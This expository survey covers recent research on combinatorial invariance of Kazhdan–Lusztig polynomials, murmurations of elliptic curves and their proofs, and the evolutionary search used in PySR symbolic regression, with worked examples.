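The general definition does not use the number 4 or any other label, so it can be checked on an unlabeled graph. *Double shortcuts of standard hypercube decompositions* (Zannoni, 2026) states two conditions for a permutation z in [u, v], with the interval [z, v] as the upper part. First, if two different two-arrow paths lead from x to y, and everything on them except possibly x lies in the upper part, then x must lie there too. Second, for every p in the upper part, any set of arrows that enter p from outside the upper part must span a hypercube, provided that no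 path of arrows connects any two of their starting points.

Blundell, Buesing and colleagues (2022) give the resulting formula in *Towards combinatorial invariance for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials*. It computes the polynomial from the hypercubes and the smaller interval. Every interval has a canonical decomposition that comes from the extremal reflections, and they prove that the formula is correct for this decomposition. They conjecture that it is correct for every hypercube decomposition.

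Only the conjecture would settle combinatorial invariance. Suppose two intervals have the same unlabelled graph. We can copy the canonical decomposition of the first onto the second, where it is still a hypercube decomposition because the definition uses only dots and arrows. But it may not be the canonical decomposition of the second interval, so the theorem does not guarantee that the formula gives the right polynomial there. If the formula works for every hypercube decomposition, as conjectured, the same calculation, working up from smaller intervals, gives both polynomials, so they are equal.

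Davies and colleagues checked the conjecture by computer on all of the roughly three million intervals in the groups up to $S_7$, and on more than 130,000 intervals from $S_8$ and $S_9$, each with a different graph. They found no exception. The first knot conjecture was tested less thoroughly, whereas the check up to $S_7$ was exhaustive and so could not have missed an unusual family of intervals in those groups. An exception could still first appear in a group larger than $S_7$.

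### Human progress after 2021

Mathematicians first tried the formula on *lower intervals*, which start at the identity permutation, 123…N, and for which earlier work had already proved invariance by a different method. In *The BBDVW Conjecture for Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials of lower intervals*, Barkley and Gaetz (2024) proved the hypercube conjecture for these intervals, the first non-trivial class for which anyone had done so. They also adapted hypercube decompositions to prove invariance for elementary intervals, which include lower intervals.

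Other researchers rewrote the formula in terms of paths. Let $\widetilde R_{u,v}(q)$ be the sum of $q^h$ over all increasing paths with h arrows. It carries the same information as $R_{u,v}$, and proving invariance for it is equivalent to proving the original conjecture. Given a decomposition, a *shortcut* is a permutation p in the upper part such that no shortest path from u to p touches the upper part before reaching p. Write d(u, p) for the number of arrows in a shortest path. The new formula is

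$$\widetilde R_{u,v}(q)=\sum_{p}q^{d(u,p)}\,\widetilde R_{p,v}(q),$$

where the sum runs over the shortcuts.

We can test the formula on all of $S_3$, from 123 to 321. The upper part contains the permutations that start with 3, which are 312 and 321. One arrow leads from 123 to 321, while 312 is two arrows away. Both are shortcuts, so the formula gives q·1 + q²·q = q + q³. Counting increasing paths gives the same answer, because one path has the single label (1 3) and the other has the labels (1 2), (1 3) and (2 3).

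The formula holds for the *standard* decompositions, of which an interval has at most four. Each one fixes either the position of the largest or smallest number, or the number in the first or last position. To extend the formula to other decompositions, *A note on Combinatorial Invariance of Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials* (2024) uses two decompositions in succession. The first list contains every endpoint reached from u by a shortcut for the first decomposition followed by a shortcut for the second, together with the total distance. Reversing the order of the decompositions gives a second list. If the two lists agree, both decompositions give the same polynomial.

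The note conjectures that all decompositions in a well-behaved class can be linked by a chain of such agreements. This statement about graphs doesn't involve Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, but it would imply combinatorial invariance for symmetric groups. In a computer check up to $S_6$, the lists agreed for every pair in the class, which is more than the conjecture requires. In May 2026 Zannoni proved that chains of agreement link all the standard decompositions of any interval. Her proof matches each double shortcut in one order with a double shortcut in the other, but it does not cover non-standard decompositions.

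A rival approach uses flipclasses instead of hypercubes. Every two-arrow path in a Bruhat graph has a partner with the same start and end. Replacing a two-arrow stretch of a longer path with its partner is a *flip*, and a *flipclass* consists of all the paths that flips can turn into one another. The eight paths from 1324 to 3412 form a single flipclass, and one of them is increasing. For symmetric groups, the number of increasing paths in a flipclass is the same for every permitted ordering of the labels. If flipclasses with the same structure always have the same number of increasing paths, combinatorial invariance follows.

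By May 2026, this approach had been used to prove invariance for all intervals up to length 10 in symmetric groups and up to length 8 in Weyl groups, a larger family of reflection groups that includes the symmetric groups. These are the best bounds Zannoni reports. The length of an interval is the difference between the lengths of its ends. The agent that Zeng and colleagues built to train and interpret small models later reached length 12, which they list as a rediscovery of a known result.

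In *Combinatorial invariance for the coefficient of q in Kazhdan-Lusztig polynomials* (January 2026), Barkley, Gaetz and Lam proved that the graph determines the coefficient of q for intervals of any length. Their theorem holds in all Coxeter groups, the general family of groups generated by reflections. They also proved that the graph determines the whole polynomial for intervals of length at most 6 in these groups. In the ten-permutation example, the coefficient of q is the only one in doubt. Longer intervals can have polynomials of much higher degree, and the theorem does not determine their other coefficients.

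### The proof of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, nearly five years after Davies and colleagues published their candidate formula, OpenAI released a proof of the combinatorial invariance conjecture. The company announced it in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* as one of hundreds of new mathematical results from an internal frontier model.

The proof appeared while others were working on the conjecture. Zeng and colleagues' agent had spent 62 research sessions on the problem and had proved restrictions on how invariance could fail at length 13. Zeng and colleagues now note in their paper that OpenAI's result subsumes the agent's. Caselli and Marietti (2026), whose main motivation was the conjecture, had already finished a preliminary version of *A simple classification of the special matchings in the symmetric group*.

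Caselli and Marietti build on special matchings, the older tool that had settled the case of lower intervals. A *special matching* pairs each permutation in an interval with a neighbor one level up or down, respecting the order, and gives a step-by-step way to calculate the polynomial. The interval from 1324 to 3412 has none. If 1324 were paired with one of the four permutations directly above it, the other three would need three different partners of length 3 above that one, but the interval contains only two. Caselli and Marietti get around this by reconstructing a larger interval that does have a special matching. Their algorithm works from the unlabelled graph and covers every interval whose bottom permutation has length 0 or 1, including this example. Such algorithms are useful even if the polynomial is proved to depend only on the graph, because the proof may not give a convenient way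 to compute it.

Combinatorial invariance can now also serve as a step in other arguments. *Polytopal invariance for Lusztig's q-weight multiplicities* (2026) concerns quantities that equal Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials after a change of normalization. It proves that the shape of a certain polytope determines these quantities, and it conjectures that polytopes of the same shape come from isomorphic intervals. If this conjecture is true, combinatorial invariance gives a second proof of the theorem. The paper reports an explicit isomorphism in each of more than 73,000 comparisons, with intervals of up to 263,448 elements.

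The stronger conjectures do not follow from invariance, because two intervals with the same graph could have the same polynomial even if some hypercube decomposition gave a wrong answer for both. Esposito, Marietti and Paolini report in *Flip Combinatorial Invariance for flipclasses with small residues* (2026) that the flipclass conjecture is also unsettled. They proved a first substantial case in November. Alternating between two kinds of flip always produces a closed cycle of paths. For Weyl groups, a flipclass has exactly one increasing path if and only if none of these cycles contains more than eight paths. The example from 1324 to 3412 has a single cycle of eight paths, the most this condition allows.

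The conjecture needs its restriction to Weyl groups. In the symmetry group of the icosahedron, which is not a Weyl group, some cycles of ten paths have one increasing path and others have two, so the structure of the flips does not determine the count. Two AI models, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, suggested a formula that the authors then proved, and supplied both the statement and the proof of another theorem in the paper.

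## From averaged data to a limit theorem: murmurations of elliptic curves

The knot and Kazhdan–Lusztig projects each began with a suspected relation between known quantities, but in number theory, four mathematicians found a pattern that nobody had suspected. They wanted to know why simple classifiers could predict the rank of an elliptic curve. When they averaged the classifiers' inputs over many curves, the averages rose and fell in long, regular waves, which they called *murmurations* after the shifting shapes of starling flocks. Mathematicians have since proved exact formulas for the pattern in related families, but not for elliptic curves sorted as in the original plots.

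### Counting points on a curve

An *elliptic curve* is the set of solutions of a cubic equation such as

$$y^2+y=x^3-x,$$

provided that the curve has no sharp point and does not cross itself. This curve has infinitely many rational solutions and rank 1. The curve y² + y = x³ + x² + x has only two, (0, 0) and (0, −1), and curves with finitely many have rank 0. Nobody knows an algorithm that finds the rank of every elliptic curve.

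It is much easier to count solutions modulo a prime p, where two numbers are equal if they leave the same remainder on division by p. Take the first curve and p = 5. As x runs from 0 to 4, x³ − x has remainders 0, 0, 1, 4, 0. As y runs from 0 to 4, y² + y has remainders 0, 2, 1, 2, 0. So x = 0, 1 and 4 each match two values of y, x = 2 matches one, and x = 3 matches none. That makes seven solutions, and number theorists add one more "at infinity". The total, written #E(F₅), is 8. The quantity that matters here is the difference

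$$a_p=p+1-\#E(\mathbb F_p),$$

so $a_5 = 6 - 8 = -2$. A negative $a_p$ means that the curve has more points than the p + 1 expected by chance. The size of $a_p$ never exceeds 2√p.

Curves of higher rank tend to have more points, and so more negative values of $a_p$. *Murmurations* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds up $a_p$ over the primes below 100 for both curves and gets −14 for the curve of rank 1 and 31 for the curve of rank 0. An early form of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture makes the tendency exact by stating that, for a curve of rank r, the sum of $a_p\log p/p$ over primes up to x, divided by log x, should approach ½ − r.

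Each curve also has a conductor and a root number. The *conductor* N measures the curve's complexity, and its prime factors are the primes at which the curve acquires a sharp point or a crossing. For y² + y = x³ − x the conductor is 37. The *root number* ε is 1 or −1 and comes from the curve's *L-function*, a series $\sum a_n n^{-s}$ built from the point counts. The L-function has a symmetry that exchanges s and 2 − s, and ε is the sign in that symmetry. Curves of rank 0 have ε = 1 and curves of rank 1 have ε = −1. The parity conjecture extends this to all even and odd ranks.

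A *modular form* is a highly symmetric function of a complex variable, with its own coefficients $a_n$, L-function and root number. Its weight k and level N specify its symmetries. The *newforms* of level N are the basic modular forms of that level that do not come from a lower level. By the modularity theorem, which extends Andrew Wiles's work on Fermat's Last Theorem, every elliptic curve of conductor N has the same $a_p$ as some newform of weight 2 and level N.

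### From a classifier to an average

Yang-Hui He, Kyu-Hwan Lee and Thomas Oliver had represented each curve by a list of its $a_p$ and trained a logistic regression to predict the rank. According to Douglas and Lee, one such experiment used 300 values of $a_p$ for each of 32,000 curves and reached nearly 99% accuracy. Several experts objected that the classifier might be detecting only the root number, which already separates rank 0 from rank 1.

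In *Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (He, Lee and colleagues, 2022), the three and Alexey Pozdnyakov tested this objection on curves of rank 0, 1 and 2. They used 20,000 curves of each rank, with conductors up to 100,000, and 1,000 values of $a_p$ for each curve. The classifier scored 0.961 for rank 0 against rank 1 and 0.996 for rank 0 against rank 2. Curves of rank 0 and rank 2 should have the same root number, so the classifier must have used something else to tell them apart.

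Part of the answer was the known tendency of higher-rank curves to have more points. A smaller classifier, trained to separate ranks 0 and 1 from higher ranks, used only the ten primes up to 29 and was about 95% accurate. All ten of its weights were negative, so more points meant a higher predicted rank. But ten primes gave only about 70% accuracy in separating rank 0 from rank 1, and a classifier needed many more primes to separate them well.

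The group then applied *principal component analysis*, which finds the weighted sum of the inputs that varies most across a dataset, without using the ranks. On 8,600 curves of rank 0 and 1 with conductors between 7,500 and 10,000, this sum separated the two ranks well. When the group plotted the sum's weights in order of the primes, they formed a smooth, decaying wave. Seewoo Lee (2025), in *How automorphic forms and elliptic curves fly?*, credits Pozdnyakov, then an undergraduate, with working out the pattern behind the wave.

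The step was to drop the classifier and take a plain average:

$$f_r(p)=\text{the mean of } a_p(E)\text{ over curves } E \text{ of rank } r \text{ with conductor in a fixed range.}$$

The group counted each set of curves with the same $a_p$ at every prime as one curve, which left 4,328 curves of rank 0 and 5,194 of rank 1 in the range from 7,500 to 10,000. For rank 0, the average was positive at small primes, peaked near p = 397, crossed zero near 1,151, reached a low near 1,787 and crossed zero again near 2,731. The rank 1 average was close to the mirror image of the rank 0 average. The waves grew taller and longer as p increased, and they crossed zero at about the same primes as the weights.

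The old tendency explains the start of this plot, where rank 0 lies above rank 1, but not why the two change places. The 1,380 curves of rank 2, taken from a wider range, gave a wave similar to that of rank 0, which suggested that the pattern depends on whether the rank is even or odd.

The effect is too small to see in any one curve. Near p = 1,787, a typical $a_p$ is about 42 in size, while the average over rank 0 curves is about −2. Averaging 4,328 curves shrinks the random part to roughly 42/√4328, or 0.6, so the wave becomes visible.

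Lee objects to popular accounts in which AI found new mathematics. He writes that the experiments raised a question and people answered it. The discoverers largely agree in their 2026 retrospective, and say the decisive step was how they represented and averaged the data. They add that more advanced tools, such as saliency scores and convolutional networks, also detect murmurations, but that the previously known tendency dominates the output of these tools. Better attribution methods alone would probably have led researchers back to what number theorists already knew.

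### A function of p divided by N

Andrew Sutherland, a number theorist at MIT, read the 2022 paper when it appeared and wrote to Michael Rubinstein and Peter Sarnak about it. He grouped curves into conductor ranges that double, from M to 2M, and plotted each range against primes up to 2M. The ranges contain different curves, but the plots had the same shape and became sharper as M grew. The wave therefore depends on p/N, the ratio of the prime to the conductor. A crossing near p = 1,150 for conductors around 8,750 should recur near 11,500 when the conductors are ten times as large.

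Sutherland also replaced $a_p$ by $\varepsilon a_p$. This flips the wave for odd ranks, so one average can include all curves. Sutherland (2025) points out in *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height* that the replacement also cancels a negative bias that affects both root numbers equally. He found similar waves for many other L-functions, including those of modular forms of higher weight.

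The pattern almost vanished when he sorted elliptic curves by other measures of size, such as the height of their coefficients or the discriminant. Curves of similar height can have very different conductors, which puts them at different points of the wave at a fixed prime, so their contributions cancel.

In 2023 Sarnak proposed a general definition. A family of L-functions has a *murmuration density* if the average of their coefficients at p, weighted by the root number and taken over members with conductor near X, approaches a function of p/X alone as X grows. Lowry-Duda (2025), in *On murmurations and trace formulas*, explains how Sarnak connected this to the zeros of L-functions. Nicholas Katz and Sarnak had predicted that zeros near the central point are distributed like the eigenvalues of random matrices. A standard identity converts statements about these zeros into statements about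 sums of coefficients over primes of size about $N^\theta$, where N is the conductor. The predicted behavior jumps at θ = 1, and murmurations show this jump in finer detail because they occur at primes comparable to N.

The size of the family also affects how much averaging is needed. Burrin, Kuperberg and colleagues (2026), in *Murmurations in the depth aspect*, note that there are on the order of X² newforms of a fixed weight whose level is square-free (not divisible by any square above 1) and at most X. That is enough for the average at a single prime to stabilize. A family with only about X members also needs an average over nearby primes.

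### Zubrilina's theorem

Nina Zubrilina, then Sarnak's student, proved the first case for modular forms. Zubrilina (2023), in *Murmurations*, averages over all newforms of a given weight whose level is square-free and lies between X and X + Y, where Y is somewhat smaller than X. Let P be a prime and y = P/X. In weight 2 the average of $\varepsilon(f)\,a_f(P)$ over these newforms f approaches

$$M_2(y)=\alpha\sum_{1\le r\le 2\sqrt y}\nu(r)\sqrt{4y-r^2}+\beta\sqrt y-\gamma y$$

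as X, Y and P go to infinity together. The constants are products over all primes, with values α ≈ 3.97, β ≈ 7.86 and γ ≈ 17.03. The factor ν(r) depends on the primes dividing r, with ν(1) = 1 and ν(2) = 11/7.

For y up to ¼ the sum is empty, and the density is β√y − γy. It falls from 0.78 at y = 0.1 to −0.33 at y = 0.25. The term for r = 1 then enters and raises the density to 1.01 at y = 0.5, but by y = 1 the density has dropped to −2.30. A new term enters at every y = r²/4 and leaves a kink in the graph.

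The proof starts with two operations on the modular forms of level $N$. The Hecke operator $T_P$ multiplies each newform $f$ by $a_f(P)$. The Atkin–Lehner involution $W_N$ multiplies it by its root number $\varepsilon(f)$, up to a sign that depends only on the weight. The sum of $\varepsilon(f)\,a_f(P)$ over all newforms is therefore, up to that sign, the trace of their composition, which can be computed without finding the individual forms.

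Martin Eichler and Atle Selberg showed how to express such traces through *class numbers*, which count quadratic expressions ax² + bxy + cy² with a given discriminant, treating two as the same if a change of variables turns one into the other. Zubrilina used a version by Nils-Peter Skoruppa and Don Zagier. For weight 2, a square-free N > 1 and a prime P that does not divide N, it gives

$$\sum_f \varepsilon(f)\,a_f(P)=\tfrac12H(4PN)+\sum_{1\le r\le 2\sqrt{P/N}}H(4PN-r^2N^2)-(P+1),$$

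where H(D) is the class number for discriminant −D, with a few symmetric expressions counted as fractions.

Level 37 is small enough to check by hand, with only two newforms of weight 2. One belongs to the curve y² + y = x³ − x, with $a_2=-2$ and ε = −1. The other belongs to a curve of rank 0, with $a_2=0$ and ε = 1. For P = 2 the left side is (−1)(−2) + (1)(0) = 2. On the right, 2√(2/37) is less than 1, so the middle sum is empty. The class number H(296) is 10, so the right side is 10/2 − 3 = 2 as well.

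The formula also shows where each part of the density comes from. A class number H(D) is roughly √D times a factor that fluctuates with D. The first term thus has size √(PN), and the term for r has size

$$\sqrt{4PN-r^2N^2}=N\sqrt{4P/N-r^2}.$$

The number of newforms of level N is roughly proportional to N. Dividing the trace formula by this number turns its three parts into multiples of √y, √(4y − r²) and −y, which make up $M_2$.

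The hard part is the fluctuating factor, which by Dirichlet's class number formula equals the series Σ χ(n)/n divided by π, where every χ(n) is 1, −1 or 0. When n is a perfect square, χ(n) is never −1, but for any other n the signs largely cancel as the level N varies over the interval from X to X + Y. Zubrilina cut the series off at a finite point, bounded the terms that cancel, and summed the terms where n is a square to obtain the constants. The interval has to be short compared with X, so that √D hardly changes across it, but long enough for the signs to cancel.

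*Inventiones mathematicae*, a leading journal, published Zubrilina's *Murmurations* in July 2025. In September 2026, Nelson, Ross and colleagues pointed out several gaps in the proof in their paper *On murmurations*. For weights above 2, the trace formula contains an additional factor that depends on r. *Murmurations* printed this factor outside the sum over r and then omitted it from the estimates. The factor is 1 in weight 2, so the omission does not affect that case. For the other weights, Nelson and colleagues proved the same formula with a corrected argument. They also replaced the proof of a later theorem about smoothed averages. The original proof assumed the Riemann hypothesis and moved an integral past singularities without accounting for them. The new proof does not need the hypothesis. All the theorems they examined still hold, though the repair took four people and about 25 pages.

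Results for other families followed, mostly through other trace formulas. Kyu-Hwan Lee, Oliver and Pozdnyakov treated Dirichlet characters, which are periodic functions on the whole numbers. For complex characters of one parity, the density is cos(2πy), so the wave in p/N is easiest to see in this case. Jonathan Bober, Andrew Booker, Min Lee and David Lowry-Duda fixed the level at 1 and let the weight grow, assuming the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Kuan and Lesesvre (2025), in *Murmurations using Petersson trace formula*, widened the range for that family under a similar assumption. Burrin and colleagues proved the case where the level is an odd power of a fixed prime, and *Murmurations in the Depth Aspect for Maass and Modular Forms* (2026) extends it to even powers, again assuming the hypothesis.

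The theorem has also led to further work on classifiers. In *Universal murmuration and Hecke augmentation*, Hua and Mok (2026) proved that coefficients at prime powers $P^k$ follow the same weight-2 density, at position $P^k/X$. They then extended a linear classifier for elliptic curves with inputs calculated from the squares and cubes of its existing ones. Accuracy in predicting the root number rose by 0.74 percentage points on average, but the same inputs made three-way rank prediction slightly worse.

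### The fitted curve and the proved formula

Before any of these proofs existed, the discoverers had fitted a formula to their averages:

$$y=A\,x^{\alpha}\sin(Bx^{\beta}).$$

Here x is the prime, y is the average of $a_p$, and α and β are unrelated to Zubrilina's constants. They fitted the four parameters separately for each rank and each conductor range of width 1,000. Some of the results for rank 0 were:

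| Conductors | A | α | B | β | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000–6,000 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 7.48 |
| 8,000–9,000 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.53 | 7.30 |
| 11,000–12,000 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 7.31 |
| 14,000–15,000 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 7.16 |

Zubrilina rewrote her density as a sum of waves. For large y, up to a bounded error, $M_2(y)$ is a constant times

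$$y^{1/4}\sum_{d\ge1}\sum_{s\ge1}w_{d,s}\,\cos\bigl(\pi(4s\sqrt y/d-3/4)\bigr),$$

where the weights $w_{d,s}$ are 0 unless d is square-free and otherwise shrink roughly like $(ds)^{-3/2}$. This formula describes all newforms of weight 2, so it should not match the elliptic curve data exactly. It does show which features of the fit were meaningful.

Of the fitted parameters, the exponent β inside the sine came closest to the proved result. Every fitted β lay between 0.51 and 0.54, and the proved wave depends on √y, which gives an exponent of ½. The height of the proved waves grows like $y^{1/4}$, while the fitted α ranged from 0.16 to 0.30. The discoverers made no claim about the rate of growth. If the angle is proportional to √(p/N), B should fall like 1/√N, by a factor of 0.62 from the first row to the last. The fitted values fell by factors of 0.58 for rank 0 and 0.70 for rank 1. The discoverers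 had noticed that B falls as the conductor rises, but could not state the relation exactly while β was also free to vary.

The fit used a single sine, so it could not represent the many waves in Zubrilina's sum. In that sum, the wave with d = 2 has half the frequency of the leading one and about 80% of its height, and infinitely many smaller waves follow. The fitted curves for conductors from 8,000 to 9,000 first cross zero near p = 700, whereas the averages over a slightly wider range around those conductors first cross near p = 1,151. The second crossings agree much better, at about 2,600 for the fitted curves and 2,731 for the averages. Nobody could have read the sum of waves off the fitted parameters. It came from the trace formula, which mathematicians had developed decades earlier for other purposes.

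### Why the theorem does not cover elliptic curves

Elliptic curves correspond to the newforms of weight 2 whose coefficients are all rational, and these are rare. A prime level near 9,000 has about 750 newforms of weight 2. In the range the discoverers studied, from 7,500 to 10,000, each conductor has on average about four elliptic curves of rank 0 or 1, by their method of counting. A trace sums over all the newforms of a level, and no known trace formula sums over only the rational ones. Lowry-Duda concludes that this approach cannot handle such sparse families.

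The density for all newforms also cannot serve as an approximation for elliptic curves. Zubrilina notes that the curve that best fits the elliptic curve data differs from the one in her theorem. Explaining the oscillations in the elliptic curve data requires another method.

### Elliptic curves ordered by height

The alternatives so far do not order curves by conductor. Every elliptic curve over the rational numbers can be written as y² = x³ + Ax + B with integers A and B, and its *height* is the larger of 4|A|³ and 27B². Curves up to a given height are easy to list and average over because the pairs (A, B) lie in a rectangle.

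Cowan (2024), in *Murmurations and ratios conjectures*, derived murmurations for this ordering from unproved assumptions. The main one is a ratios conjecture, a prediction, modeled on random matrices, for averages of quotients of L-functions. Cowan converted its description of the zeros of the L-functions into a statement about sums over primes. The evidence for ratios conjectures is extensive, but nobody has yet worked out how to compute the density from his formula, so it cannot be compared with data.

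In *Murmurations for elliptic curves ordered by height*, Sawin and Sutherland (2025) proved a version without such assumptions. They first had to make the pattern visible again. Following a suggestion from Bober, they average $\varepsilon a_p$ for each curve over the primes $p$ for which $p/N$ lies in a chosen interval, and then average over curves. This compares curves with different conductors $N$ at the same point in the oscillation.

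Their proof applies the Voronoi summation formula to one curve at a time. For a smooth weight W that vanishes outside a bounded range, the formula says

$$\frac1N\sum_{n\ge1}W\!\left(\frac nN\right)\varepsilon\,a_n=\sum_{n\ge1}\frac{a_n}{\sqrt n}\int_0^\infty 2\pi\sqrt u\,W(u)\,J_1(4\pi\sqrt{un})\,du,$$

where $J_1$ is a Bessel function, which looks like a slowly fading wave. The root number and the conductor appear only on the left. To average the right side over curves, one needs only the average of $a_n$ for each fixed n. This depends on the remainders of A and B after division by powers of the primes dividing n, and as the height grows, these remainders become evenly spread. The averages vanish unless n is a perfect square m². The limit is therefore an explicit sum over m, with density

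$$2\pi\sqrt u\sum_{m\ge1}\frac{c(m)}{m}\,J_1(4\pi m\sqrt u),$$

where u stands for n/N and c(m) is a product of computable factors, one for each prime dividing m.

This theorem sums over all whole numbers n, while murmurations concern primes. Sawin and Sutherland came closer to the prime case with a second theorem, which keeps only those n with no prime factor up to a bound P. They let the height of the curves go to infinity first and then let P grow. Since a number with no small prime factors behaves statistically much like a prime, they conjecture that the resulting density also holds for primes. To prove this, they would have to let P grow along with the height, which they consider very difficult.

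They tested the conjecture on curves of height up to 2²⁸, about 268 million, dividing the range of p/N from 0 to 1 into 2,000 intervals. The data agreed well with the prediction but lay slightly below it throughout. This gap shrank as the height grew, and it did not appear when the sum ran over numbers without small prime factors, so it seems to be a feature of the primes themselves.

*Murmurations in short intervals for elliptic curves ordered by height* (Kumar, November 2026) shows that, for curves of height up to X, the formula in the theorem about all n still holds when the interval for n/N shrinks almost as fast as $X^{-3/10}$. The hard part is controlling how quickly the average of $a_n$ approaches its limit. Kumar also removed a superfluous factor from the summation formula printed by Sawin and Sutherland. The paper began as undergraduate work at Princeton, with Will Sawin as adviser,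 and Kumar states that he wrote it without AI.

### The people, the dates and the open case

After Sutherland and Sarnak recast the observation as a question about p/N, one person answered it for modular forms within about a year. Workshops on murmurations followed in July 2023 and November 2024.

| Made public | Result | Authors | Unproved assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Observation for elliptic curves, He and colleagues | 4 | – |
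| 2023 | Modular forms of square-free level, Zubrilina | 1 | none |
| 2023 | Modular forms of growing weight, Bober and colleagues | 4 | generalized Riemann hypothesis |
| 2024 | Elliptic curves by height, Cowan | 1 | ratios conjecture and others |
| April 2025 | Elliptic curves by height, not restricted to primes, Sawin and Sutherland | 2 | none |
| March 2026 | Modular forms whose level is an odd prime power, Burrin and colleagues | 5 | none |
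| September 2026 | Corrected proofs for Zubrilina's theorems, Nelson and colleagues | 4 | none |
| November 2026 | Shorter intervals for curves by height, Kumar | 1 | none |

More than four years of work have produced no theorem for the ordering by conductor. Nobody has proved that the averages approach a limit or proposed a formula that covers all conductors. Number theorists know almost no statistics of elliptic curves ordered this way, and Sawin and Sutherland call the prospects for even a partial result "grim".

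They do conjecture a density for curves whose conductor is prime. It is similar to the one for height but has simpler factors. *BSD Invariants and Murmurations of Elliptic Curves* (2026) compares this prediction with data. Its first version also claimed a link between murmurations and an invariant called the Tate–Shafarevich group. Even a proof for all conductors would describe curves grouped by root number, whereas the original plots grouped them by rank. To recover those plots, mathematicians would also have to show that curves of rank 2 and above are too rare to affect the averages.

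## How symbolic regression searches for a formula

The discoverers of murmurations chose the form of the wave they fitted, and a computer adjusted only its four parameters. Symbolic regression searches for both the form and the parameters. A researcher supplies data and a list of permitted operations, such as addition, multiplication and cosine, and a program builds candidate formulas from those operations. The data can be measurements or the outputs of a trained network that the researcher wants to replace with a formula.

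### A formula as a tree

Most programs store a formula as an *expression tree*. The leaves are variables and constants, and every other node is an operation that acts on the branches below it. The documentation of PySR, an open-source program that Miles Cranmer first released in 2020, contains a small example. It generates 100 data points with five inputs each, $x_0$ to $x_4$, and calculates the output as

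$$y = x_0^2 + 2.5382\cos x_3 - 0.5.$$

The program sees only the data. One of the candidates it finds is $x_0^2 + 2.4566\cos x_3$, which has this tree:

```
              +
           /     \
         ×         ×
        / \       / \
      x₀   x₀  2.4566  cos
                        |
                        x₃
```

The tree has eight nodes, so PySR gives the formula a complexity of 8. Users can give some operations more weight than others, because simplicity depends on the field. In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Science with PySR and SymbolicRegression.jl*, Cranmer (2023) points out that the dilogarithm function may look ordinary to a particle physicist but very strange to someone who studies fluids.

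### One round of evolutionary search

PySR keeps populations of formulas and improves them by copying the better ones with random changes. PySR's *API Reference* gives a default of 31 separate populations with 27 formulas each. In one population, a round goes like this:

1. The program draws 15 formulas at random and ranks them by error. The best one wins with a probability of 98.2%. Otherwise the program drops it and gives the next best the same chance.
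2. It copies the winner and makes a random change, or *mutation*. It may replace an operation, alter a constant, insert a node or delete a branch. If the winner is $x_0\cdot x_0 + x_3$, inserting a cosine above $x_3$ gives $x_0\cdot x_0 + \cos x_3$.
3. In about 2.6% of cases it performs a *crossover* instead, in which two winners exchange branches. For example, $x_0\cdot x_0 + x_1$ and $\exp(\cos x_3)$ can become $x_0\cdot x_0 + \cos x_3$ and $\exp(x_1)$.
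4. The new formula replaces the oldest one in the population, even if the oldest is good. Cranmer adopted this rule to keep a population from settling too early on one form.
5. After many such steps, the program simplifies the formulas and fits their constants with a standard optimization method.

Fitting the constants can greatly improve a formula. Suppose a mutation turns $\cos x_3$ into $1\cdot\cos x_3$, which has the same value. The optimizer can then change the 1 to 2.4566, which reduces the mean squared error from 1.37 to 0.25. The program has to delay simplification, because even an expression that equals zero, such as $x\cdot x - x\cdot x$, may become $x\cdot x - x\cdot y$ at the next mutation.

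When the program ranks formulas, it also multiplies each error by a penalty that grows with the number of recent formulas of the same complexity. This keeps the search from concentrating on one level of complexity. Good formulas occasionally migrate between populations, and the program records the most accurate formula at each complexity.

### Choosing between error and complexity

For the example above, the record looks like this:

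| Complexity | Formula | Mean squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4325 | 42.354 | 0 |
| 3 | $x_0^2$ | 3.437 | 1.256 |
| 5 | $x_0^2 - 0.2809$ | 3.358 | 0.012 |
| 6 | $x_0^2 + \cos x_3$ | 1.368 | 0.898 |
| 8 | $x_0^2 + 2.4566\cos x_3$ | 0.246 | 0.857 |
| 10 | $x_0^2 + 2.5382\,(\cos x_3 - 0.19699)$ | 0.000 | infinite |

A longer formula can always fit at least as well, so the lowest error alone is a poor guide. The score is the drop in the logarithm of the error per node added since the previous row. Going from the constant to $x_0^2$ adds two nodes and gives a score of ln(42.354/3.437)/2 = 1.256. Subtracting 0.2809 adds two more nodes and barely reduces the error.

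By default, PySR discards every formula whose error is more than 1.5 times the lowest, then picks the one with the highest score from the rest. Here only the formula in the last row remains, and it is correct, since 2.5382 × 0.19699 = 0.5.

Noise can change which formula the program chooses. If each value of $y$ contained random noise with a variance of 1, every error in the table would rise by about 1. The formula with eight nodes would have an error of about 1.25 and the correct one about 1, so both would remain eligible. Their scores would be about 0.32 and 0.11, and the program would choose the shorter formula, which lacks the −0.5. The correct formula would still be on the list, and a scientist who read the whole list might recognize it.

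### How many formulas there are

The example allows two operations that join two branches (addition and multiplication), four that act on one branch (cosine, sine, exponential and reciprocal), and six kinds of leaf (five variables and a constant). Let $T_n$ be the number of trees with $n$ nodes. Then $T_1 = 6$, and for larger trees

$$T_n = 4\,T_{n-1} + 2\sum_{i=1}^{n-2} T_i\,T_{n-1-i}.$$

The first term counts trees with a one-branch operation at the top, and the sum counts those with addition or multiplication at the top. This gives 168 trees with three nodes, 10,176 with five and about 608 million with ten. With 20 nodes, the limit set in the example, there are about 5 × 10¹⁸. For large trees, each additional node multiplies the number by almost 11.

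Many of these trees are the same formula written differently, such as $x_0 + x_1$ and $x_1 + x_0$. But the count treats every constant as one leaf, although a constant can take any value. PySR's example run tries only hundreds of thousands of formulas, well under 1% of the trees with ten nodes.

Probably no fast method can find the best-fitting formula in every case. Virgolin and Pissis (2022), in *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*, proved that such a method would yield fast methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe it is impossible to solve all of those problems quickly, though nobody has proved it.

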